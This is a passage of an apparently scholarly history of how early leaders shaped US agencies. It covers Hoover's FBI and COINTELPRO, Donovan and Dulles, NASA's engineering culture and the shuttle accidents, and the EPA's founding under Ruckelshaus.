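- The Attorney General, or an assistant attorney general, would direct its investigations.
- It would remove incompetent and unreliable staff.
- It would recruit men of good character and ability, preferably with some legal training.

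The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) quotes Stone's reasoning that a police force endangers liberty when it looks into people's opinions as well as their conduct. Yet Stone chose Hoover to carry out the reforms, because Hoover was known in the department as honest and efficient. Roger Baldwin of the American Civil Liberties Union was skeptical, so Hoover met him and said he had played an "unwilling part" in the earlier abuses, though Hoover's letters about bail suggest he was willing. Baldwin believed him and told the press that the department's "red-hunting" days were over.

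So 1924 was a refounding, and Stone was responsible for at least as much of it as Hoover. The FBI's authorized history, Don Whitehead's *The FBI Story* (1956), instead credits Hoover with setting the terms. In its account, he accepts the job only on condition that the Bureau stays out of politics and hires on merit, and Stone agrees. Founder legends like this make it hard to judge what a first leader actually did.

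### Hoover's tools

Hoover's most basic tool was control over who worked for him. Special agents were outside the competitive civil service, so he could hire, move and fire them with few of the restrictions that other agency heads faced. The professional standards were partly the idea of Stone, who had asked for legal training, and Hoover looked for lawyers and accountants. In WBUR's *Understanding J. Edgar Hoover's America* (2022), his biographer Beverly Gage says he wanted a tight-knit group of college-educated professionals "just a lot like him". Hoover himself chose to recruit many agents from his own university, George Washington, or from his fraternity, Kappa Alpha, which had begun in 1865 as a defender of the defeated white South.

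Lawyers and accountants helped the Bureau win cases, which helped it gain independence. They probably also influenced what the Bureau considered real work, since lawyers learn to build cases that end in court.

Hoover controlled his agents through discipline. Headquarters inspectors visited field offices without warning, and Hoover punished faults with letters of censure, demotions and transfers. Unlike Forest Service rangers, who could usually see a transfer as a step toward promotion, FBI agents might well see one as exile. In 1970 Hoover learned that an agent in New York, Jack Shaw, had criticized the Bureau in a letter written for a college course. He ordered Shaw to Butte, Montana, and Shaw resigned.

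This discipline protected the Bureau's reputation for honesty, but it also kept it from taking on some work. Gage thinks Hoover was slow to pursue organized crime partly because he feared bribes would corrupt his agents. He also had few federal laws to use against it at the time.

The central files came from Hoover's earlier career. He had worked at the Library of Congress as a young man, and by 1920 his intelligence division had an index of more than 150,000 cards, which staff could search by person, organization or city. Stone stopped the political investigations but thought he needed an act of Congress to destroy the files, so the Bureau kept them, which made it much easier to resume the investigations. Local police needed the Bureau's identification records, which covered more than ten million people by 1939, and this gave Hoover friends in every state. Hoover also collected scandal about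 prominent people, including presidents. The American Scholar's *Head of the State*, a review of Gage's biography, observes that this material gave him power because he seldom used it.

In 1930 Congress made the Bureau responsible for compiling national crime figures from local police reports, so Hoover became the official source on whether crime was rising. He also went to congressional budget hearings with totals of convictions, fines and recovered property. Stolen cars were an easy way to raise these totals, because local police often found the cars and the Bureau could still count them. Agents who wanted to please headquarters therefore had reason to prefer many quick cases to one slow one.

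Finally, Hoover relied on publicity. He was lucky at first, because Hollywood's new production code in the 1930s stopped studios from making films in which the criminal wins, and they went looking for heroes just as FBI agents were having gunfights with famous bank robbers. He then set up a wing of the Bureau to produce articles, books and press releases. Gage says he believed that an agency has to sell its work if it wants public support and money. Underhill (2012), in *J. Edgar Hoover and the Rhetorical Rise of the FBI*, argues that this propaganda, together with coercion, helped him expand the Bureau and undermine his superiors. One former Attorney General gave some direct evidence that Hoover's superiors had lost control, telling the Church Committee that, as a matter of political reality, he could not have stopped what the Bureau was doing in the 1960s.

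### How Roosevelt's directives widened the work

For about a decade Hoover mostly kept to Stone's limit. The Bureau accepted volunteered information about communists but did not investigate them. When a congressman proposed in 1931 to give it that power, Hoover opposed the idea and pointed out that the Bureau had "never been established by legislation". He told the Attorney General that secret inquiries into lawful activity would expose the Bureau to criticism. He was objecting to the risk, and he stopped objecting once a president was willing to share it.

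In August 1936 Hoover told President Franklin Roosevelt that communists practically controlled the West Coast longshoremen's union and planned to take over the mine workers' union and the Newspaper Guild. He said that controlling all three would let them paralyze the country. Roosevelt asked for "a broad picture" of communist and fascist activity. Hoover explained that they could get around the lack of a statute because the 1916 wording let the Bureau investigate anything the State Department asked it to. The Secretary of State made the request, and the Attorney General approved it orally. Stone had raised the same possibility with Hoover in 1924, and Hoover now followed almost exactly the steps he had described then.

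Hoover's orders to field agents went further than what surviving records show he told his superiors. He told agents to collect information on any group that advocated replacing the government by illegal methods, whether or not it had foreign ties. In 1938 he advised against asking Congress for a law, because a debate would draw attention to the program. The next year he complained that other departments were trying to "literally chisel into this type of work". Roosevelt settled the matter by giving all espionage and sabotage investigations to the FBI and the two military intelligence services.

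Congress learned of the program only after war broke out in Europe. Hoover told a House committee in November 1939 that his 150 extra agents would go when the emergency ended, and he repeated the promise in 1941. But the Cold War began soon after the war ended, and the intelligence work continued.

Roosevelt and Hoover both wanted this expansion, so it is hard to say how much of it was Hoover's doing. German and Soviet espionage was a real threat, and another director would have had trouble refusing the president. But Hoover supplied the alarming report, the legal argument and the case for secrecy. Of the changes Stone made in refounding the Bureau, the hiring standards survived because Hoover wanted them too, but the ban on political investigations lasted little more than a decade, as the Church Committee noted. The ban was only an Attorney General's instruction, and nobody inside the Bureau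 had much reason to defend it.

### What the Church Committee found

The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) describes the secret programs that grew out of this work. In 1956, after Supreme Court rulings made it nearly impossible to prosecute members of the Communist Party, the Bureau began trying to disrupt the party directly. It started similar programs against the Socialist Workers Party (1961), white supremacist groups (1964), Black nationalist groups (1967) and the student-based New Left (1968). Agents used methods the Bureau had developed against foreign spies.

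Headquarters approved 2,370 actions. Some were silly, such as mailing *Reader's Digest* articles to college administrators, but others were cruel or dangerous. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, falsely labeled members of violent groups as informers, and encouraged fighting between rival groups. Field offices reported at least four assaults as "results".

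From late 1963 until Martin Luther King Jr.'s death in 1968, the Bureau tried to destroy his standing as a civil rights leader. It mailed him a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers took as a threat to release it unless he killed himself.

Hoover's system of control did not restrain these programs. Supervisors in Washington weighed the riskier proposals, but they asked whether the harm to the target was worth it. The man who had run the intelligence division for ten years testified that he never heard anyone ask whether a course of action was legal or ethical. The Bureau's usual statistics did not prompt concern either. Between 1960 and 1974 the Bureau opened more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, and after 1957 nobody was prosecuted under the main laws meant to justify them. Such a record in ordinary criminal work would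 have embarrassed Hoover in front of the budget committee.

*Creating criminals* (Cope, 2013) traces the Bureau's choice of targets to its culture. Agents were mostly white, middle-class and college-educated, and Cope argues that they saw themselves as guardians of respectability. For example, an agent who went to Mississippi in 1964 remembered young civil rights workers as hostile "troublemakers", but described an older activist as dignified and easy to work with, although they wanted much the same changes. This is one man's recollection from more than forty years later. The theory also does not easily explain why the Bureau targeted King, a minister with a doctorate. Cope says it went after him because he had criticized it in public, but internal documents from 1963 put more emphasis on his growing influence after the March on Washington.

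### How much support he had

Gage corrects the usual story mainly by arguing that Hoover was very popular for most of his career, often because of his campaigns against radicals. His approval ratings in 1953 and 1954 ran from the seventies to the nineties, and many people saw him as the responsible alternative to Senator Joseph McCarthy. The Church Committee agreed that the public and all branches of government had substantially supported the main aims of domestic intelligence.

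Presidents of both parties found the Bureau useful. Roosevelt asked it to file the names of people who had sent telegrams opposing his defense policy, and Lyndon Johnson had it check on his 1964 opponent's staff. Johnson had exempted Hoover from compulsory retirement earlier that year.

This is evidence for the rival explanation that continuing conditions, in this case a long Cold War and presidents who wanted political information, kept the Bureau from changing. A different director would have faced the same demands. But the public's support for fighting communism did not extend to the Bureau's forged letters, which it knew nothing about, and Hoover's own publicity wing had helped make him popular. He also sometimes went against public opinion, as when he opposed the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans, which the government carried out anyway.

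### A plan that failed

Hoover suffered his clearest defeat near the height of his reputation. The FBI ran US intelligence work in Latin America during the Second World War, and in 1945 Hoover proposed expanding this work worldwide. He already had trained staff and a working network. But President Harry Truman told his budget director that the FBI should return to its prewar size, according to a history published by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Truman set up a small central intelligence group in 1946 and the CIA in 1947, over Hoover's strenuous objections.

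The tools that protected Hoover at home were of little use here. Police chiefs and newspaper readers had no strong views about who should collect intelligence in Europe, but the Army, the Navy and the State Department did, and their leaders could appeal directly to the president. Truman also worried privately that the FBI was becoming a secret police force. In 1939 Hoover had won a similar fight with the State Department because Roosevelt and the Attorney General took his side. He had real bureaucratic autonomy, but he still needed the president's consent to expand into new territory.

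### What survived Hoover

In 1968, while Hoover was still in office, Congress required the Senate to confirm future directors, and in 1976 it limited each to a single ten-year term. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that senators debating the 1968 law discussed Hoover's age, the FBI's growth under him and the need for closer oversight after he left. Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) finds that Congress meant the term to restrain presidents as well as directors.

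The ten-year term limit adopted after Hoover has restrained directors better than it has protected them from presidents. No statute limits the president's power to remove a director (Chu and Hogue 2011, *FBI Directorship*). Bill Clinton fired William Sessions in 1993, and Donald Trump fired James Comey in 2017. Only Robert Mueller has served a full ten years under the limit, and Congress then gave him two more.

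The Church Committee held its 1975 hearings on the FBI so that Congress could write legal standards for the bureau. Congress regulated national security wiretaps in 1978, but it never passed a general charter, and the 1916 wording about "other investigations" is still in the US Code. The main restraint came from Attorney General Edward Levi, whose 1976 guidelines required specific facts before agents could open a full domestic security investigation. These investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by the end of 1976, though much of the drop came before the guidelines took effect.

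The political surveillance that made Hoover notorious shrank within about four years of his death, even though most agents had joined under him. This is strong evidence that the surveillance depended more on secrecy, permissive superiors and Hoover himself than on a deep-rooted culture. Cope sees more continuity, and argues that even after the Bureau's practices had changed, its dealings with the American Indian Movement in the 1970s still reflected its old ideas about respectable citizens.

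The preference for cases that end in court seems to have lasted much longer. The FBI named national security its top priority in 1998, but the 9/11 Commission found that the Bureau did not shift its staff to match. In 2000, twice as many agents still worked on drugs as on counterterrorism. The Bureau judged performance by arrests, indictments and convictions, so lengthy intelligence investigations did little for an agent's career. An internal study found that about two-thirds of the Bureau's analysts were not qualified for their jobs.

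Much of this looks like Hoover's system of statistics, still in use almost thirty years after his death. The system is probably the best candidate for a lasting effect of his leadership on the FBI, because it continued even after leaders clearly changed what they said they wanted. Still, Congress and federal prosecutors also kept rewarding convictions, and legal restrictions discouraged agents from sharing intelligence. Hoover's tight central control, however, had not lasted. Director Louis Freeh cut headquarters staff in the 1990s and gave more power to the field offices, some of which then paid little attention to national priorities.

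In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the September 11 plot, divided almost evenly between the CIA and the FBI. She blamed structure, culture and career incentives in both agencies, and politicians who had little to gain from reforming them. The CIA's failures make it harder to blame Hoover for the FBI's, since he had no role in running the CIA. After the attacks, FBI director Robert Mueller moved many agents to counterterrorism. A 2011 U.S. Senate report credited him with helping to make the FBI effective at it, though its purpose was to support extending his term.

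Kash Patel, a longtime ally of President Trump according to Fox News' *Kash Patel* (2026), became director in 2025. That August the Bureau dismissed several senior officials, three of whom sued, alleging political retribution. Turnover at the top has continued, and International Business Times' *FBI's No. 2 Official Plans December Exit* (2026) reports that deputy director Christopher Raia plans to retire in December. Some of Hoover's methods remain in use. Patel (2026) promotes the Bureau's improved technology under his own name in *The new FBI*, and the FBI publicized crime statistics before one of his Senate hearings, according to CBS News' *FBI Director Kash Patel to testify before Senate panel*. But most modern agencies advertise their successes. The director's relationship with the White House has changed more. Hoover built a position that let him outlast presidents, and no director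 since has had a comparable one.

### Hoover, Donovan and Dulles

*Early Leader Effects on the Process of Institutionalization Through Cultural Embedding* (2002), a Virginia Tech dissertation, compares Hoover with two early leaders of US foreign intelligence. William Donovan ran the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA, and Allen Dulles ran the CIA from 1953 to 1961. It applies Schein's list of ways founders embed a culture, and concludes that all three men used several of them and that their attitudes seem to have affected how the FBI and CIA developed. It relies on existing histories and covers only leaders already famous for their influence, so it can't show how often such efforts fail.

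If all three men used similar methods, the most obvious explanation for Hoover's much stronger hold on his agency is time. Hoover had 48 years, long enough for nearly everyone in the Bureau to owe him their career. Donovan had about three before Truman closed the OSS in 1945. Dulles had almost nine, but he was the fifth head of central intelligence and inherited an agency that others had organized. The Church Committee describes how his contacts in government, law and the press did a lot for the agency's standing, but such contacts mostly leave with the person who has them. Dulles left after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

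Donovan's case suggests that a leader's influence can also outlast an organization through the people who worked there. He badly wanted to run the CIA but never did. According to American Heritage, he called Dulles "young and inexperienced" when Dulles got the job at about sixty. But Dulles had worked for Donovan in the OSS, as had three later CIA directors: Richard Helms, William Colby and William Casey, who held the post until 1987.

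## How NASA inherited its engineering culture and what became of it

The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the US civilian space agency, inherited whole organizations, whereas William Donovan's influence reached the CIA through a few people who had worked for him. NASA opened on October 1, 1958 with about 8,000 employees, nearly all of them from an aeronautics research body that dated from 1915. Within two years it had also taken over two groups of rocket engineers from the Army. NASA's first administrator had some say in which units joined, but the engineers in those units already had firm ideas about how to do their work.

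### What the Space Act required

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Congress responded with the *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958*, which President Dwight Eisenhower signed the following July. The act put a civilian agency, NASA, in charge of the country's space activities, except for weapons, military operations and national defense, which stayed with the Defense Department. The president would settle disputes over which agency was responsible. The act also required NASA to involve outside scientists in planning its measurements and to provide for the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of its results.

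The 1958 Space Act listed eight objectives and required NASA's work to serve "one or more" of them. They included expanding knowledge of space, building better vehicles, preserving US leadership and cooperating with other countries. Supporters of small scientific satellites and supporters of racing the Soviets to the moon could both cite this list. The list mentioned safety once, as one of five qualities to improve in aircraft and spacecraft. The act also let NASA run its own laboratories and hire contractors, but did not specify how to divide the work between them.

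NASA's founding statute specified where most of its staff would come from. It abolished the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) and transferred all of NACA's employees, property and records to NASA. It also gave the president four years to transfer related units from other departments. The administrator could fill up to 260 scientific, engineering and administrative posts outside the civil service rules, far fewer than the thousands of people who came from NACA. The statute therefore probably influenced NASA's culture more through these transfers than through its objectives.

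### The units NASA took over

Like the EPA twelve years later, NASA was largely an assembly of existing units:

| Unit | Joined NASA | Staff | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACA | October 1958 | About 8,000 | Aeronautics research and flight testing |
| Navy satellite group (Project Vanguard) | November 1958 | 157, soon joined by 63 colleagues | Scientific satellites |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) | December 1958 | Employees of the California Institute of Technology | Army missiles |
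| Wernher von Braun's Army rocket team | July 1960 | 5,367 civil servants | Army missiles and large rockets |

NACA had three large laboratories, in Virginia, California and Ohio, and two small test sites. In his diary, *The Birth of NASA* (1993), NASA's first administrator, T. Keith Glennan, calls NACA's staff able but says they had little experience managing large projects. The historian Roger Launius, who wrote the diary's introduction, thinks they brought technical competence, a commitment to doing research themselves and a distaste for politics. The Navy group had a similar outlook.

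The Army units were harder to manage. Glennan thought JPL's bright young staff had gotten their way with the Army because they knew so much more than their supervisors. Von Braun had led development of the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany, and many of his senior engineers had worked for him there. They had a strong group identity and were used to designing and building rockets in their own workshops.

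These units had different habits, but they agreed that good engineers should work on hardware themselves and test it hard, a view that no single founder at NASA taught them.

### What Glennan chose

Many people in Washington expected Hugh Dryden, NACA's director, to run the new agency, but his caution about competing with the Soviets had annoyed members of Congress. Eisenhower instead chose Glennan, the president of an engineering college in Cleveland, who had also managed a Hollywood studio and served on the Atomic Energy Commission. Glennan was just as wary of a race and accepted only on the condition that Dryden become his deputy. This fits the ally principle, since Eisenhower wanted a sensibly paced program and picked someone who would probably have favored one anyway.

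Glennan's most important decision was to send most of NASA's money to companies, universities and other outside institutions. He thought the federal government was growing too large, and he expected NACA's engineers to ask for more staff and laboratories. The decision went against the habits of the people he had inherited, but any administrator might have had to do much the same. At Glennan's first budget meeting, his staff proposed asking for $615 million, about six times NACA's annual budget, and NACA's laboratories could not have absorbed so much money quickly.

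He also pursued the Army's rocket engineers, although his own staff were unenthusiastic. The Secretary of the Army, Wilber Brucker, called him a "young whippersnapper" and refused to split up von Braun's team. The Army gave up JPL as a compromise, and von Braun's team followed in 1960.

Glennan's plans for what NASA should do did not last as long. He wanted steady scientific and technical progress, and opposed missions whose main purpose was propaganda. In May 1961, four months after Glennan left, President John F. Kennedy committed the country to landing a man on the moon by the end of the decade. Glennan told Eisenhower that this was "a very bad move". NASA met that goal using the centers Glennan had acquired and the contractors he had insisted on.

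### The culture McCurdy described

In *Inside NASA* (1993), the public administration scholar Howard McCurdy used interviews and a survey of NASA's professional staff to reconstruct what its early engineers believed and how their beliefs fared. He traced the early culture to the research and development organizations that formed NASA. Its main norms were to test everything thoroughly, keep enough technical work in-house to understand it, and give engineers direct experience with hardware. Staff also believed that NASA should hire exceptional people and let them take risks, and they accepted that some projects would fail.

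NASA had plenty of failures to accept in the early 1960s, as McCurdy describes in an article for the agency's *Academy Sharing Knowledge* (2008). The first six Ranger spacecraft, which were supposed to photograph the moon, all failed. For Gemini, the two-person program that prepared for the moon landings, engineers designed an inflatable wing to bring the capsule down on land. It kept failing in tests, so NASA went back to parachutes and ocean landings. Gemini's costs grew by more than 40%.

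NASA's leaders responded by bringing in officers and methods from the Air Force missile program. The methods included systems engineering, which uses formal reviews and control over design changes to make sure the parts of a complicated machine work together. In the same issue of ASK Magazine, the historian Stephen Johnson estimates that this approach, along with backup parts and tests in space-like conditions, cut failure rates for robotic spacecraft from around 50% to between 5% and 10%. Von Braun's team avoided systems engineering but still built very reliable rockets.

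In-house skill also helped NASA control its contractors. One rocket scientist compared the relationship to that of a professor with students. Contractors built most of the hardware, but NASA's engineers knew enough about it to challenge their work.

McCurdy argues that the effort to reach the moon helped erode this culture. The Air Force methods brought more layers of management and paperwork, and more contracting meant engineers spent more time supervising other people's work. NASA's budget then fell sharply from its peak in the mid-1960s. With fewer new projects and less hiring, the workforce aged, and young engineers had fewer chances to build something and learn from its failure. Government was also becoming more bureaucratic overall. The early tolerance of risk and failure was among the norms that weakened, according to a short review in ASK Magazine's *ASK Bookshelf*.

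The survey evidence supports part of this argument. NASA's history office surveyed scientists and engineers again in October 2006, in a similar way to earlier surveys (NASA 2007). McCurdy reports that respondents agreed by six to one that NASA had "turned over too much of its basic engineering and science work to contractors". They still believed NASA hired exceptional people, but thought it gave them too little hands-on work.

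Most of these employees had joined long after Glennan left, so the belief in doing technical work in-house had outlasted much of the practice. The survey is weaker evidence that the early years were as good as people remembered. There is no matching survey of NASA's engineers from 1960, and veterans of the moon landings had reason to remember their methods fondly. Engineers in many organizations would also rather build things than supervise contractors.

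### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The space shuttle, a partly reusable spacecraft that first flew in 1981, was NASA's main project after the moon landings. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift it. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. On January 28, 1986, a joint failed and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

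In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that over several years they and their engineers had come to see a dangerous fault as normal. She called this the normalization of deviance. She disputed the widely held view that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

The design standard allowed no hot-gas damage to the O-rings. When gas eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers investigated. Their tests suggested that a ring could lose nearly twice as much material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind it. They concluded that the damage was acceptable. That decision became a precedent, and they compared later damage with the margin they had calculated instead of the original standard of no damage.

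In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan explains why the warnings did not change their minds. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, so a repair seemed to have worked. Others seemed too unusual to matter. In January 1985, after a very cold night in Florida, hot gas got past the first ring in two joints, but engineers did not expect such cold again soon. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to confirm their predictions.

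In July 1985, however, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a memo that the failure of a joint could cost lives. Vaughan's theory therefore explains official decisions better than it explains what every engineer thought.

On the evening before *Challenger*'s last flight, forecasters predicted temperatures below freezing. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Cold stiffens rubber, so the rings might seal too slowly. But rings had also been damaged on one of the warmest launches, and managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, attacked the argument as inconsistent. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

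The engineers' case was much stronger than it looked. They had focused on the flights with damage, where it showed no clear link to temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer flights.

Vaughan thinks the engineers lost partly because NASA's technical culture demanded numbers and they had mainly observations and judgment. This demand normally protected crews from careless optimism. That night, managers applied it to the engineers' case for delay, so the engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe. As with the chemical and drug laws discussed earlier, the burden of proof mattered most because the evidence was uncertain.

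### Foam strikes and Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a briefcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the shuttle's left wing. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas got into the wing through the hole. The shuttle broke apart over Texas, and seven more astronauts died.

Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight, although the design rules did not allow it. NASA found foam damage even easier to accept than O-ring damage. Vaughan points out that planners had always expected to replace some of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, so foam damage looked like a maintenance issue from the start. Before *Columbia*, engineers had not written a series of memos warning about foam, as they had about O-rings.

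A large piece of foam hit one of the boosters in October 2002, and managers still allowed the next flight. Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster* reports that Linda Ham, a senior shuttle manager, privately criticized the reasoning behind that decision in an email during *Columbia*'s flight. Engineers also sought military images of the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue the images.

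The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave organizational causes as much weight as the foam strike. The board found that NASA treated the shuttle as a routine vehicle when it was still experimental, and that years of tight budgets and changing priorities had affected safety. Managers were also under pressure to finish a core section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and headquarters had sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date.

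NASA had safety staff who were supposed to challenge such decisions, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they stayed silent when the program discussed foam. They depended on the shuttle program for much of their money, and the program could waive its own technical requirements. Using the Navy's nuclear reactor and submarine safety programs as models, the board recommended an independent engineering authority, paid directly by headquarters, with sole power to grant waivers. The board predicted that people inside NASA would resist its changes, and said it would have no confidence in the shuttle's safety unless NASA made them.

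NASA began to create separate lines of technical authority and hired a consulting firm, Behavioral Science Technology, to help change its culture within three years. The firm's first survey, in February 2004, found that employees were still afraid to speak up about safety. Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004) quotes a senior NASA official as responding, "If we can't change the people, we'll change out the people," which seems unlikely to have reduced that fear.

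### Had NASA lost its founding culture or kept it?

McCurdy's history suggests that the shuttle accidents happened because NASA had lost the culture that made its early programs succeed. Vaughan partly agrees. She thinks shortages of money turned the "original, pure technical culture" of the moon program into a culture of production, which valued deadlines, efficiency and obedience to the hierarchy.

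There is good evidence that some important skills had declined. The historian Alexander Brown compared the official reports on NASA's fatal accidents and concluded, according to NASA's 2006 volume, that managers and engineers grew further apart between 1967 and 2003. During *Columbia*'s last flight, for instance, Boeing engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage from the foam. They didn't understand the model's limits, and the foam was hundreds of times larger than the objects used to produce its original data. Engineers who had built and tested the model might have trusted it less.

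But the first of those accidents happened when the founding culture was supposedly at its strongest. In January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test for the first crewed flight of Apollo, the moon program. Their sealed cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material. The engineers had plenty of money and hands-on experience, and many had come from NACA. But NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier crewed spacecraft without a fire, and they took those safe flights as evidence that the hazard was under control.

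The three official reports are also a poor measure of how NASA's culture changed. The 1967 investigators blamed bad engineering, while those in 2003 looked much harder for organizational causes, so part of the apparent decline may reflect a change in what investigators considered worth reporting. Vaughan's agreement with the Columbia board isn't independent, since she worked for it and wrote most of its chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents.

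Some traits that contributed to the shuttle accidents do seem to date from NASA's early years. Its engineers had long preferred to make each part reliable through design and testing rather than rely on statistics about how often parts failed. A simple statistical comparison of all the earlier flights could have shown that cold was dangerous. NACA's and von Braun's engineers had also learned by flying experimental machines, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, a method that requires getting used to some anomalies.

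Marshall, the home of von Braun's team, managed both the boosters that destroyed *Challenger* and the fuel tank that shed foam onto *Columbia*. But its engineers' strong traditions can't fully explain these failures, because it had also produced the very reliable Saturn rockets for the moon program.

I think the most plausible explanation combines the two readings. NASA's engineers kept their habit of flying with imperfections and learning from them, while the money, testing and in-house knowledge that had made this habit safer declined. In that case, the habit was an imprint in the strict sense. The political pressure also varied. Apollo had a deadline, but for most of the 1960s it also had the money to pursue it. Still, this explanation relies on three accidents at one agency, and a similar agency without NASA's ancestors might have made the same mistakes under the same pressures. Vaughan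 stresses that both shuttle accidents developed over years, so there was time for someone to intervene wherever the habit came from.

### Staff cuts and Artemis in 2025 and 2026

NASA lost more of its in-house expertise in 2025, when nearly 3,900 of its roughly 18,000 employees accepted the Trump administration's offers to resign with a period of paid leave. JPL laid off about 550 people that October, around a tenth of its staff. Jared Isaacman, a businessman and private astronaut who became administrator in December, then announced plans to move some work from contractors back to government employees. Staff had been asking for something like this since at least 2006, but replacing the lost experience would take years.

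Some employees also saw a threat to independent safety review. In July 2025, current and former staff published a protest letter called the Voyager Declaration. They objected to changes in NASA's system of technical authority for any reason other than safety, and said a culture of silence was returning despite the lessons of *Columbia*. The signers were self-selected and also opposed the budget cuts, so it is impossible to tell from the letter how common this view was. But many signed anonymously for fear of retaliation, which is itself a bad sign.

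An investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule found more direct evidence of trouble. Some of Starliner's thrusters failed on its first crewed flight, in June 2024. NASA brought the capsule back empty and its two astronauts home in a different spacecraft, a more cautious decision than those before the shuttle accidents. Yet when NASA published the investigation's report in February 2026, Isaacman said the failures of leadership and decision-making worried him more than the faulty hardware.

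Outside reviewers still have some influence. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the 1967 fire, and early in 2026 the panel warned that NASA was trying too many new things at once on Artemis III, then planned as the return to the moon's surface. Within weeks, Isaacman changed the mission to a test in Earth orbit and left the landing for a later flight. The program's delays may have influenced his decision as much as the panel's advice did.

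The heat shield on Orion, the Artemis crew capsule, is the closest recent parallel to the O-rings. On an uncrewed flight in 2022, material broke away from the shield in more than 100 places, which engineers had not predicted. NASA still decided to use the same design for Artemis II, the first Artemis flight with a crew. Some critics, including the former astronaut Charles Camarda, saw the old pattern returning.

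NASA's response differed in important ways, however. It held up the crewed flight while it looked for the cause, and found through tests that gas trapped inside the heat shield material had cracked it. An independent team reviewed the findings, and engineers changed the capsule's route through the atmosphere to reduce the risk. Artemis II carried four astronauts around the moon and back safely in April 2026. That is limited evidence that the decision was sound, because safe returns had also reassured people about the shuttle's O-rings and foam. But NASA had already decided to make the shield differently for later missions, so it was not treating the damage as normal.

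## How the EPA's first leader set an enforcement posture

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opened in December 1970, had less to build on than NASA, whose inherited units at least agreed on what good engineering was. Some of the EPA's pesticide staff came from an Agriculture Department program that had often tried to thwart the health department's pesticide program, and staff from both programs were now colleagues. William Ruckelshaus, the first administrator, gave the new agency a common purpose mainly by going after polluters.

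### An agency without an organic statute

President Richard Nixon sent Reorganization Plan No. 3 to Congress on July 9, 1970. It took effect on December 2 because neither house voted it down. The text, in EPA's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970), moved work from across the government:

| Previous home | What the EPA received |
|---|---|
| Interior Department | Water pollution control, studies of pesticides and wildlife |
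| Department of Health, Education, and Welfare | Air pollution, solid waste, drinking water, some radiation work, limits on pesticides in food |
| Agriculture Department | Pesticide registration |
| Atomic Energy Commission and Federal Radiation Council | Radiation standards for the general environment |
| Council on Environmental Quality | Studies of ecological systems |

In his message to Congress, Nixon called the environment "a single, interrelated system" and criticized dividing pollution work into air, water and land. Cleaning a factory's smoke, for example, can leave solid waste that pollutes the land. He wanted a separate agency because every existing department had another mission, such as promoting farming, that could bias its standards.

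But each pollution law kept its own terms when the administrator took it over, and the plan didn't explain how to rank one danger against another. Some members of Congress thought that such a large change needed legislation. Congress ratified the plan as law in 1984 but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), has never passed a single "origin statute" for the EPA. The agency wrote its own mission statement, "to protect human health and the environment". Interest groups therefore had no founding bill to fight over in the way Moe describes, and they fought over the pollution laws instead.

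Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act in the month the EPA opened, major water and pesticide laws in 1972, and laws on toxic chemicals and hazardous waste in 1976. These laws hardened the agency's internal divisions. Nixon's advisers had wanted to organize the agency by function, with units for research, standards and enforcement. Ruckelshaus planned to make this change in three steps (Williams 1993, *The Guardian*). He first kept separate offices for water, air, pesticides, radiation and solid waste alongside three functional divisions. In April 1971 he merged the five offices into two. He never took the third step, abolishing those two, because it would have drawn too much energy away from enforcement.

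Congress was divided along similar lines. In the EPA oral history *William D. Ruckelshaus* (1993), Ruckelshaus recalls asking committee chairmen to consolidate their oversight of the agency. Each agreed, provided that his own committee got control.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Studies Addressing EPA's Organizational Structure* (2006) reviewed 13 studies and noted calls for major reform of both the agency's fragmented structure and the laws behind it. In May 2026, the EPA still had separate offices for air, water, land and chemicals, more than half a century after it adopted this structure as a stopgap in its first week. But the separate laws have lasted too, and they explain the structure at least as well as a lasting influence from the agency's founding does.

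### An accidental choice of leader

Ruckelshaus was a 38-year-old lawyer who ran the Justice Department's Civil Division. As a deputy attorney general in Indiana in the early 1960s, he had toured the state in a panel truck with Jerry Hansler, a sanitary engineer, taking samples from rivers full of dead fish. When they pushed a large company, it would threaten to move to a more lenient state. He concluded that pollution would largely disappear if the federal government set standards and enforced them everywhere.

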